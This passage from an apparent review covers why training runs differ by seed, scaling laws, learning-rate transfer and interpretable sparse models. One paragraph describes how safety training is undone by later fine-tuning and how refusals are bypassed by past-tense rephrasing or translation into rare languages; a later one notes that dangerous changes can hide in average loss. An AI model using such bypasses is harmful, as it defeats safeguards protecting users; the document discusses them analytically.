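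The 100 models fell into a group of 88 and a group of 12, with larger barriers between the groups than within them. The groups averaged 84.4% and 83.9% accuracy on the standard test. A harder test used pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer", which contain the same words but don't imply each other. On this test, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The smaller group seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger group relied more on grammar, though it also used flawed shortcuts.

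Juneja and colleagues found the groups using only ordinary examples, so this method could detect a difference that nobody has written a test for. It might also work early in training. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models well inside a group became more firmly part of it as training continued, though models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group.

The groups do not always form. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest. Models based on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer initial training, formed no clear groups. Training the new final layer alone before adjusting the rest of BERT also removed most of the grouping. That change made the runs more alike, although the researchers did not identify which mechanisms had differed between them.

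In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared groups of models trained with different random seeds to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs succeeded on the longer numbers and others mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs generally grew gradually, while the most common score jumped. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

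They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Full retraining would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies of the model, gave each one new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training. When 10% of the new training data came from a multiple-choice exam, one group of copies scored near 0% because they never learned to give valid answers, while the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With the same data, all the runs of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher.

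The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured error on the exam questions instead of accuracy, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create it. But the models formed a single group when compared on overall training error. These experiments estimate how often a recipe will succeed, which is useful for planning, but they don't explain why a particular seed fails.

### How the data decide which rule a model learns

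*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) traced differences between runs to the training data. Its models turned statements into questions, so that "The dog can chase the cats that can't swim" becomes "Can the dog chase the cats that can't swim?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can't swim can run". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?", while moving the first one gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?"

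All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. Qin and colleagues varied only the statements that the models also practised copying. Some of these had centre embedding, where a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The dog that can't swim can run". None of 50 seeds produced a model that learned the correct rule when the copied statements had no centre embedding, but most did when all the statements had it. Every model scored 100% on ordinary questions.

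Centre embedding probably matters because it separates a verb from its subject. A model that predicts each word from its immediate neighbours will often get that verb wrong, so learning the structure of the sentence would reduce its errors.

Mixed data gave less consistent results. In some runs, accuracy on the unusual questions swung up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this by the average size of the change between checkpoints. If accuracy goes from 20% to 80% to 30%, the changes are 60 and 50 points, which average 55. Stable runs ended near 0% or 100%, having settled on one rule, but with some mixtures the seed determined which one.

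The variety of sentence structures also mattered. The table shows the results of changing the number of structures when all the copied statements had centre embedding.

| Different sentence structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the model only handles structures it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training, with results that depend on the seed |
| 50 or more | Stable training that ends with the correct rule |

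Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per setting on the same task. Some models learned the wrong rule even when all the copied statements favoured the correct one. The researchers suggest this happened because their data lacked variety, which would fit the table.

A developer can make nearly every seed learn the same rule by choosing the right training sentences, which is the clearest case of design in these studies. This method makes retraining more reproducible and explains why the models learned the rule, but not how they compute it. It also required knowing both rules in advance.

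### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal parts reveal which rule it has learned. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. The string `(())()` is properly nested. The string `())(` is not, even though it has two brackets of each kind, because its third character closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data included only properly nested strings and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket.

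The models had one to three layers and varied in their settings and seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but some accepted every balanced string that was not properly nested, as a model that counts would, while others rejected most of them.

Li and colleagues used only ordinary strings to look for attention heads that tracked nesting. At the end of a string, such a head distinguishes the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the models that rejected these strings didn't have one.

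A model's settings also affect which rule it learns. For new models with familiar settings, the number of layers and the weight decay predicted the rule better than the heads, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. Internal evidence was most useful for settings the predictor had not seen, where the heads still reached 0.73 while the number of layers and the weight decay did little better than chance, at 0.54.

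A second experiment is a better test of differences between seeds. Li and colleagues examined 79 models trained on the question task with the same settings. In 59 of them, an early head attended strongly to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. The presence of this head predicted, imperfectly, whether a model would mostly use the correct rule on unusual sentences. The predictor's reported accuracy implies that about 45 of the 59 did, compared with about 8 of the other 20.

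It also doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers made these heads attend equally to every available position, the models' choice of rule hardly changed. In the bracket models, the intervention strengthened the nesting rule in models with one type of nesting head and weakened it in models with another, although both types had predicted the rule about equally well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) similarly warns that, on bracket tasks, a transformer can have attention patterns that look meaningful while the information it needs bypasses attention altogether.

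Li and colleagues think prediction is a worthwhile goal even without a causal explanation. Prediction helps someone who wants to know which runs to trust, but a head that predicts a behaviour without producing it doesn't explain how the behaviour works.

The history of training helped explain one odd result more fully. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the balanced but badly nested strings by their first character alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule for ordinary strings, because it would have failed on half of the invalid ones. Many other one-layer models seemed to use the same rule for part of training and then stop using it. No one-layer model trained with weight decay still used it at the end of training.

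Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the model has learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Weight decay may remove the rule by shrinking weights the model no longer needs. This explanation fits the checkpoints and the effect of weight decay, although the researchers did not locate the leftover circuit.

### Changing the course of training

Researchers can get stronger evidence about causes by intervening during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did so in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT develops attention heads that focus on grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In three runs with different seeds, these heads formed abruptly at about the same time. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from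 ungrammatical ones.

To test whether the heads were necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the error that training minimises:

total error = prediction error + strength × attention between grammatically related words

A positive strength discourages this kind of attention, and a negative one encourages it. When the researchers discouraged it throughout training, the models never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. When they encouraged it throughout, the models improved faster at first but ended up worse.

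Discouraging a language model's attention heads from tracking grammar during only the first 3,000 training steps produced a better model than normal training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that an early focus on grammar competes with another useful strategy, and that a short delay gives that strategy time to develop. Delaying the grammar-tracking heads for too long did lasting damage to the model.

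Applying the penalty during training gives better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because it shows what the model needs in order to learn. But the penalty may also have blocked other uses of the same attention, so the result doesn't prove that the grammatical heads alone were responsible.

Chen and colleagues also report that, across seeds, models with more of this structure were not better at grammar. The heads can be necessary for an ability without explaining why one normal run has more of it than another, because if every seed develops them, the differences must come from something else.

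### Detecting stages without knowing what to look for

In all these studies, researchers chose a mechanism or a test in advance. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed developmental interpretability, a programme meant to find important stages of training without choosing either beforehand. Its main tool comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different sets of weights can give the same result.

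The tool is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely a model's weights must be set. Roughly,

volume(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

where volume(ε) is the amount of nearby weight space in which the error stays within ε of its minimum. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its error is w². To keep the error below 0.0001, w must stay between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is w⁴, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first model and 1/4 in the second. A lower coefficient means that more settings work almost equally well, so the theory counts the solution as simpler.

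The theory also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. With n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

n × error + λ × log n

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.12 and λ = 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower value, about 189 compared with 445. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution has the lower value, about 10,576 compared with 12,115. A learner could therefore adopt one solution and later replace it with another, much as Singh and colleagues observed.

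In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers that had to infer a numerical relationship from examples in the prompt. With a moderate variety of training tasks, the models first used a general method and later specialised in the relationships they had trained on. Measurements of λ supported the explanation that models use the general method first because it is simpler, then move to the specialised one because it is more accurate. Hoogland and colleagues had already used changes in λ to divide a small language model's training into stages, and induction heads formed during one of them.

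These results are promising, but they don't yet explain why two seeds differ. A change in λ indicates that the solution has changed but doesn't identify what the model has learned, so researchers still have to look for the mechanism. The formula also describes an ideal learner as its amount of data grows, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step and may never reach the solution that the ideal learner would.

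### The case for fixing finished models

Some researchers doubt that developers need to explain why models differ. A company usually releases one finished model, so everyone uses the same weights. If it behaves badly, the company can train it further or filter its answers, which costs far less than training a new model. People who work on safety also point out that models are already in use, so waiting for a theory of training would leave known harms in place.

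Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that they are fragile. Later training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if the user rephrases it in the past tense or translates it into a language that is rare in the training data. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men as chief executives, the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

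These examples show that fixes can fail, but they don't show that changing the original training would work better. There is little evidence either way for large models. The bracket models that Li and colleagues studied had at most 153,000 weights, and their question models had about 19 million. The tasks had two obvious rival rules, so the researchers knew which unusual inputs to test. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

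Repeating this work on larger models would require many seeds and many checkpoints, and few public collections have both. Yin and Steinhardt used eight checkpoints from a single run at each model size, so they could not tell whether the same heads change roles under another seed. Olmicro has the same limitation, while PolyPythias has several seeds but only small models.

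## Can theory predict the result of training?

If a theory could predict the outcome of a training run from its recipe, researchers would need fewer seeds and checkpoints. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that such a theory, learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. They want equations for aggregate quantities, such as a model's average error, and don't expect the theory to track single neurons. Physicists can similarly relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without knowing where any molecule is. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence, each with a parallel in physics.

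| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps, which learn the strongest patterns in the data first | The hydrogen atom |
| Informative limits | Networks with infinitely many neurons per layer | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws and the edge of stability | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
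| Training settings with separable effects | Rules for adjusting the learning rate to a model's size | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
| Universal behaviour | Similar representations in separately trained models | Different materials that behave alike near a critical point |

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. They hope theorists can work out when the assumptions of interpretability research hold, such as the assumption that features are directions. In return, interpretability researchers would supply mechanisms for theorists to explain.

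### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, to its size:

L = E + A × N^(−α)

In the formula L = E + A × N^(−α), L is the loss, N is the number of weights, E is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and A × N^(−α) is the reducible part. Researchers estimate E, A and α from models they have already trained. If α = 0.3, a model ten times as large has about half the reducible loss, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.50. With E = 2.0 and a reducible loss of 0.8, the total falls from 2.8 to 2.4. Another tenfold increase lowers it only to 2.2.

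A fuller version adds a similar term for the amount of training data, so developers can use it to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. The two most influential studies reached conflicting conclusions about how to do this. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, which meant that many early language models had been trained on too little text.

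Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count the weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think the main problem is poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.

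The most impressive test so far comes from Marin, an open research project. *About Delphi* reports that the team published a forecast of the final loss before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute of the training run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

The standard formula alone was not enough to achieve this. *Meta Models* (2026) compares predictions for the seven largest Delphi runs. The average error was 0.149 for the standard formula, 0.018 for Marin's forecast, and 0.009 for a machine-learning model that corrected the formula using the smaller runs. The machine-learning model was less accurate on the largest run, where its error was 0.032. Its predictions also come with no explanation, so the improved accuracy did not add understanding.

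A scaling law doesn't necessarily carry over to a different family of models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Scaling laws also predict average performance, which was already the most reproducible result of training. The PolyPythias models reached similar average scores with every seed, apart from two failed runs, but often gave different answers to individual questions.

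### Why the loss follows a power law

Scaling laws have no established explanation. One candidate, described by the research institute IAIFI, is that data contain a few strong patterns and many faint ones, with their strength falling off as a power law. Larger models and datasets capture ever fainter patterns, so the remaining error also falls as a power law.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) turns a version of this idea into a formula for text. It uses two exponents. The benefit still available from context beyond n tokens shrinks as n^(−γ), and the data needed to detect a link between tokens n positions apart grows as n^(2β). With P tokens of training data, a model can therefore use a context of about P^(1/2β) tokens, and its reducible loss falls as

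P^(−γ/2β)

If γ were 0.3 and 2β were 1.5, the exponent would be 0.2, and ten times as much data would cut the reducible loss by about 37%.

The formula matched the losses of GPT-2-style models trained on collections of text that included simple children's stories. But the researchers estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most data, so they did not predict everything in advance. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the field, explains that predicting an exponent would be a very good test because this single number has to reflect the data, the architecture and the training algorithm.

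### Predicting the whole loss curve

The loss throughout a training run can be as predictable as the final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights, giving each size the amount of data that made best use of its compute. When they rescaled every loss curve so that both the compute and the reducible loss equalled 1 at the end of training, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. If the learning rate fell to zero during training, then for much of the run the rescaled curves varied less between sizes than the original curves for a single size varied between random seeds.

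Part of this agreement comes from dividing each curve by the run's own final loss, which forces all the curves to meet at the end and removes some of the variation between seeds. But this division doesn't guarantee agreement, since the curves separated when the researchers used the wrong amount of data or failed to adjust the learning rate to the model's size.

Developers can therefore use a departure from the shared curve as a warning. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that this method identified numerical faults in large language-model runs early enough to save computation. *Abra* (2026) found the same kind of agreement in models that generate images, and *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to test scores and the size of the weights. The shared curve helps a team check that a new run is following the recipe, but it doesn't show what the model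 is learning.

### Scores on particular tasks

People usually care about what a model can do, not its average loss, but test scores can stay flat while the loss improves. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 25%, but a wrong answer stays at 30%. A model that picks the most likely answer is wrong both times. Marin found that its smaller models' scores stayed near chance even as the probabilities improved smoothly, so the team predicted the probabilities first and then converted them to scores.

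The conversion from loss to task scores often fails. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly minor choices also changed the results. On one question-answering test, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data looked better. On another test, the trend was smooth in one study but irregular in a second that used different models and answer options.

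More recent attempts have done better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) used models with up to 17 billion weights and predicted test accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those it fitted, a much shorter extrapolation than Marin's 300-fold forecast of loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, because averaging the losses hides changes that cancel out. Across 66 tasks, it did 44% better than a standard formula.

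Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their training data are the same. This would explain why comparisons between datasets are unreliable, but it doesn't always hold for individual runs. The copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B that Zhao and colleagues trained had similar overall errors but split into two groups on a multiple-choice exam. Even when it does hold, researchers need to know the shape of the curve that relates loss to score.

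### Transferring settings from small models to large ones

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low makes training slow, and one that is too high makes it unstable. Trying many rates on a large model takes too much compute, so developers tune the rate on a small model and need a rule for adjusting it to the large one.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, supplies such a rule. It came from theorists' work on infinitely wide networks. In one version of that limit, the activations inside the network barely change during training, so it learns no new features. Theorists looked for a way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates that keeps the activations changing at any width, meaning any number of neurons per layer. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is

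new learning rate = old learning rate × old width / new width

A learning rate of 0.004 at width 256 therefore becomes 0.00025 at width 4096, because the new network is 16 times as wide.

This is because Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the network's width. A neuron sums one contribution from each input, and μP assumes that the changes to its weights all push this sum in the same direction. If every input has size 1, a step in the small network can change the sum by 256 × 0.004 = 1.024. In the wide network, the same learning rate would change it by 4096 × 0.004 = 16.384, but the reduced rate keeps the change at 4096 × 0.00025 = 1.024.

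This rule makes training behave more consistently across model sizes, and many developers of open models have used versions of it. The mathematical support is much narrower. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a fixed value as width grows, but only for networks without nonlinear steps.

The usual explanation for why μP works also seems to be mostly wrong in practice, so the rule's success does not confirm the theory behind it. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with up to a billion weights and found that μP's assumption about the direction of the changes holds only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay keeps the changes similar across widths, if developers raise the weight-decay setting by the same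 factor as they lower the learning rate. A longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, could provide most of the benefit of μP.

A purely empirical rule may even work better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, measured the best learning rates for models with 550 million to 3 billion weights and fitted this formula:

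learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Here D is the number of training tokens. The fitted rule lowers the learning rate by about 40% for ten times as many weights and by about 55% for ten times as much data. The researchers then trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted rule led to clearly better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests than an extended version of μP. The researchers tested only one type of architecture, so μP may do better on others. Marin combined the two approaches for Delphi, using a μP-style transfer rule with a correction that halves the learning rate for every tenfold increase in data.

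### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which part of the space of weights a run ends up in. The relevant measure is sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In a model with one weight w and a loss of ½sw², the sharpness is s and the slope is sw. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, subtracts the slope times the learning rate η:

new w = w − ηsw = (1 − ηs) × w

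If η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and approaches the minimum at 0. If s = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and keeps growing. The boundary between the two outcomes is s = 2/η, or 20.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several image networks and found that training kept working after the sharpness passed 2/η, the point at which this argument suggests it should fail. The sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value while the loss continued to fall, a state they called the edge of stability. Later work explained that as the weights swing from side to side across a steep valley in the loss, they also drift towards a flatter part of it, which lowers the sharpness again.

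*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) gives an equation for the smooth path through the middle of these swings, and the equation accurately predicted the long-term course of training. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the equation's original derivation was heuristic and gives a more careful one for losses with very steep valleys. *Edge Flow* (2026) tests a related equation on small networks.

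Most of this evidence concerns full-batch training, in which every step uses the entire training set. Developers of language models use a small random batch at each step. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports early evidence that the choice of optimizer determines where the edge lies in random-batch training too, but it studied only one learning problem.

The result shows that sharpness is highly reproducible under full-batch gradient descent, since the learning rate predicts it across architectures. It also explains how training can continue at learning rates that should make it unstable. But runs with different seeds start from different weights and can reach the same sharpness by different paths. Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear why sharpness rises or how it affects the features a network learns.

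### Objections to a theory of deep learning

Many researchers doubt that a theory is possible, because decades of work have not produced one and the networks that theorists can solve are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that theorists can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and that a theory of one part of training can be useful without explaining the whole model. The Delphi forecast supports the last point, since it was made without solving the equations of a model with 25 billion weights, which nobody can do. But a collection of partial theories would fall short of Simon and colleagues' goal of a single account of training, representations and final weights.

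*Quick paper review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known. It calls μP the main exception, but says engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or with a toy model. It also reports that engineers said academic theory had not helped them with language models.

Simon and colleagues point out that many laws of physics began as unexplained observations. This is a fair defence of finding laws before explaining them, but physicists did eventually derive Kepler's laws from deeper ones, and nobody has done this for scaling laws. The review probably underestimates how much μP is used. Kosson and colleagues report that configuration files for the commercial model Grok-2 suggest its use, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a key paper on it. But the experiments by Kosson and colleagues support the reviewer's doubts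 about how much the theory explains.

A LessWrong reader of *Quick paper review* argued that theories of learning are already sophisticated, so their failure to explain language models suggests that what's missing is a theory of data. The reviewer answered that the network matters too, since a rock can't learn from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also want theories of both the data and the network. This seems right, because the attempt to derive scaling exponents from text needs assumptions about how efficiently a model learns from that text.

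Simon and colleagues also consider whether AI might understand itself before people do. They think human experts will remain involved for some time, though this is hard to know. Their better argument is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it.

The most serious objection for interpretability is that the average loss can tell us almost nothing about a particular behaviour. Suppose a change in behaviour raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million. The average rises by 0.000005, which is 1/3,600 of the average error of Marin's forecast, so even a dangerous change could be undetectable in the average loss. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone of auditing it.

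Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit, but reply that researchers need to study models at several levels and that mechanistic interpretability can connect the mathematics of training to behaviour. For now, that connection exists mainly in simple cases. Theorists have modelled how induction heads form and why small networks use angles for clock arithmetic, but these models are far simpler than the ones whose loss Marin predicted.

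## Can models be built to be easier to understand and to reproduce?

Neither theory nor interpretability research can yet fully explain a large trained model. An alternative is to restrict a model before training so that people can understand it afterward.

In the influential paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models rather than explain black boxes after the fact. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that explaining such models afterwards tends to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

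*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. To the usual objection that a readable model will be less accurate, it replies that most people never try to build one. The corrected civil war studies support this view, since complex models did no better than logistic regression. Logistic regression is also easy to reproduce. With a small penalty on large weights, its error has a single lowest point, so training leads to the same weights wherever it starts.

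A logistic regression on a few readable variables cannot produce fluent text, so researchers who want a more understandable language model keep the neural network and restrict it. For example, they limit its connections or make it use named concepts.

### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron reads from every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections while training small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

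The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model made it much worse at the task.

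One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has just nine connections and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
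3. The copied signal raises the probability of the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a cut-off. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list inside another list scores 2/10 = 0.2 and a simple list scores 1/10 = 0.1, so the model correctly closes only the nested list with two brackets. After 40 tokens, the nested list scores only 2/40 = 0.05, so the model wrongly closes it with one.

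Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they had no other obvious reason to expect the failure. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software would narrow the gap but could not close it, so they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

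At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its readability. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model to match the dense model's computations, and they trained "bridges" to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

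### Are the small circuits real?

A readable circuit may still misdescribe the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the method for isolating circuits could also find circuits that the model did not use.

In one task, the model had to continue "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first name. Drori's search for circuits used only prompts that named one male and one female character. On these prompts, a circuit can produce the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The latter method always fails when both characters have the same gender.

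The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times on this model with different random seeds, and 77 runs found a circuit that met the target on the original prompts. Many of these circuits failed almost completely on the same-gender prompts. The model's weights were the same in every run, so all the variation came from the search.

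Drori also searched for a circuit that would follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a pattern that makes no sense in English. A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for choosing the right pronoun. By freezing the right combination of parts, the search can apparently create a behaviour that the model never had. Drori froze parts at zero rather than at their average values, and suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. This flaw in the search is not an argument against training sparse models.

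Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuit searches and tried to explain single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

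If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010, or 80%. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the increase in loss, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and still work on new text.

| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
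|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model with the same architecture | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Dense | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because the other models differ in more than sparsity. Sparse training clearly made more weights explainable, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still had no reliable rule.

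### Few active neurons

Researchers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest could be active at any position. A language model described a sample of neurons and used each description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match that loss.

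The comparison did not include a sparse network with random weights. Such a network would be a useful control because Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks can score well on similar tests.

The model is also useful for checking other methods, because the researchers know which neurons produced each MLP output. They trained an SAE on one layer's outputs, giving it the correct dictionary size and number of active features. The directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true neurons' directions. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce the layer's computation rather than just its output, reached 0.709. Even with the correct settings, then, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the parts that the model uses.

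### Would a second sparse model have the same circuits?

No published study appears to have retrained a sparse transformer from several seeds and compared the circuits. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 models, but all were trained with the same seed and data order. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between dense models trained from different seeds. But models with different circuits can still predict the same tokens poorly.

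Sparsity could make separate training runs either more or less likely to produce the same circuits. A dense network can spread the same information across its neurons in countless equivalent ways, but most of these would need more connections than a sparse network has, which leaves fewer alternatives. But small random differences early in training may decide which connections survive, and the network then has to build its circuits from those.

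### Models that use named concepts

Even in a sparse model, someone has to work out what each part means. A concept bottleneck model is instead built around concepts named in advance. It first estimates how strongly each concept applies to the input, then makes its prediction from these estimates. For example, a bird classifier might estimate how strongly "curved beak" and "striped wing" apply. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers of language models should treat such concepts as a basic design choice, like the way a model splits text into tokens.

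The main drawback is that the list may omit something the task requires. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy.

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs, seems to be the largest language model of this kind so far. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it avoids a strict bottleneck. Just before the output, it splits its activations into three parts, so that the score for every possible token is a sum:

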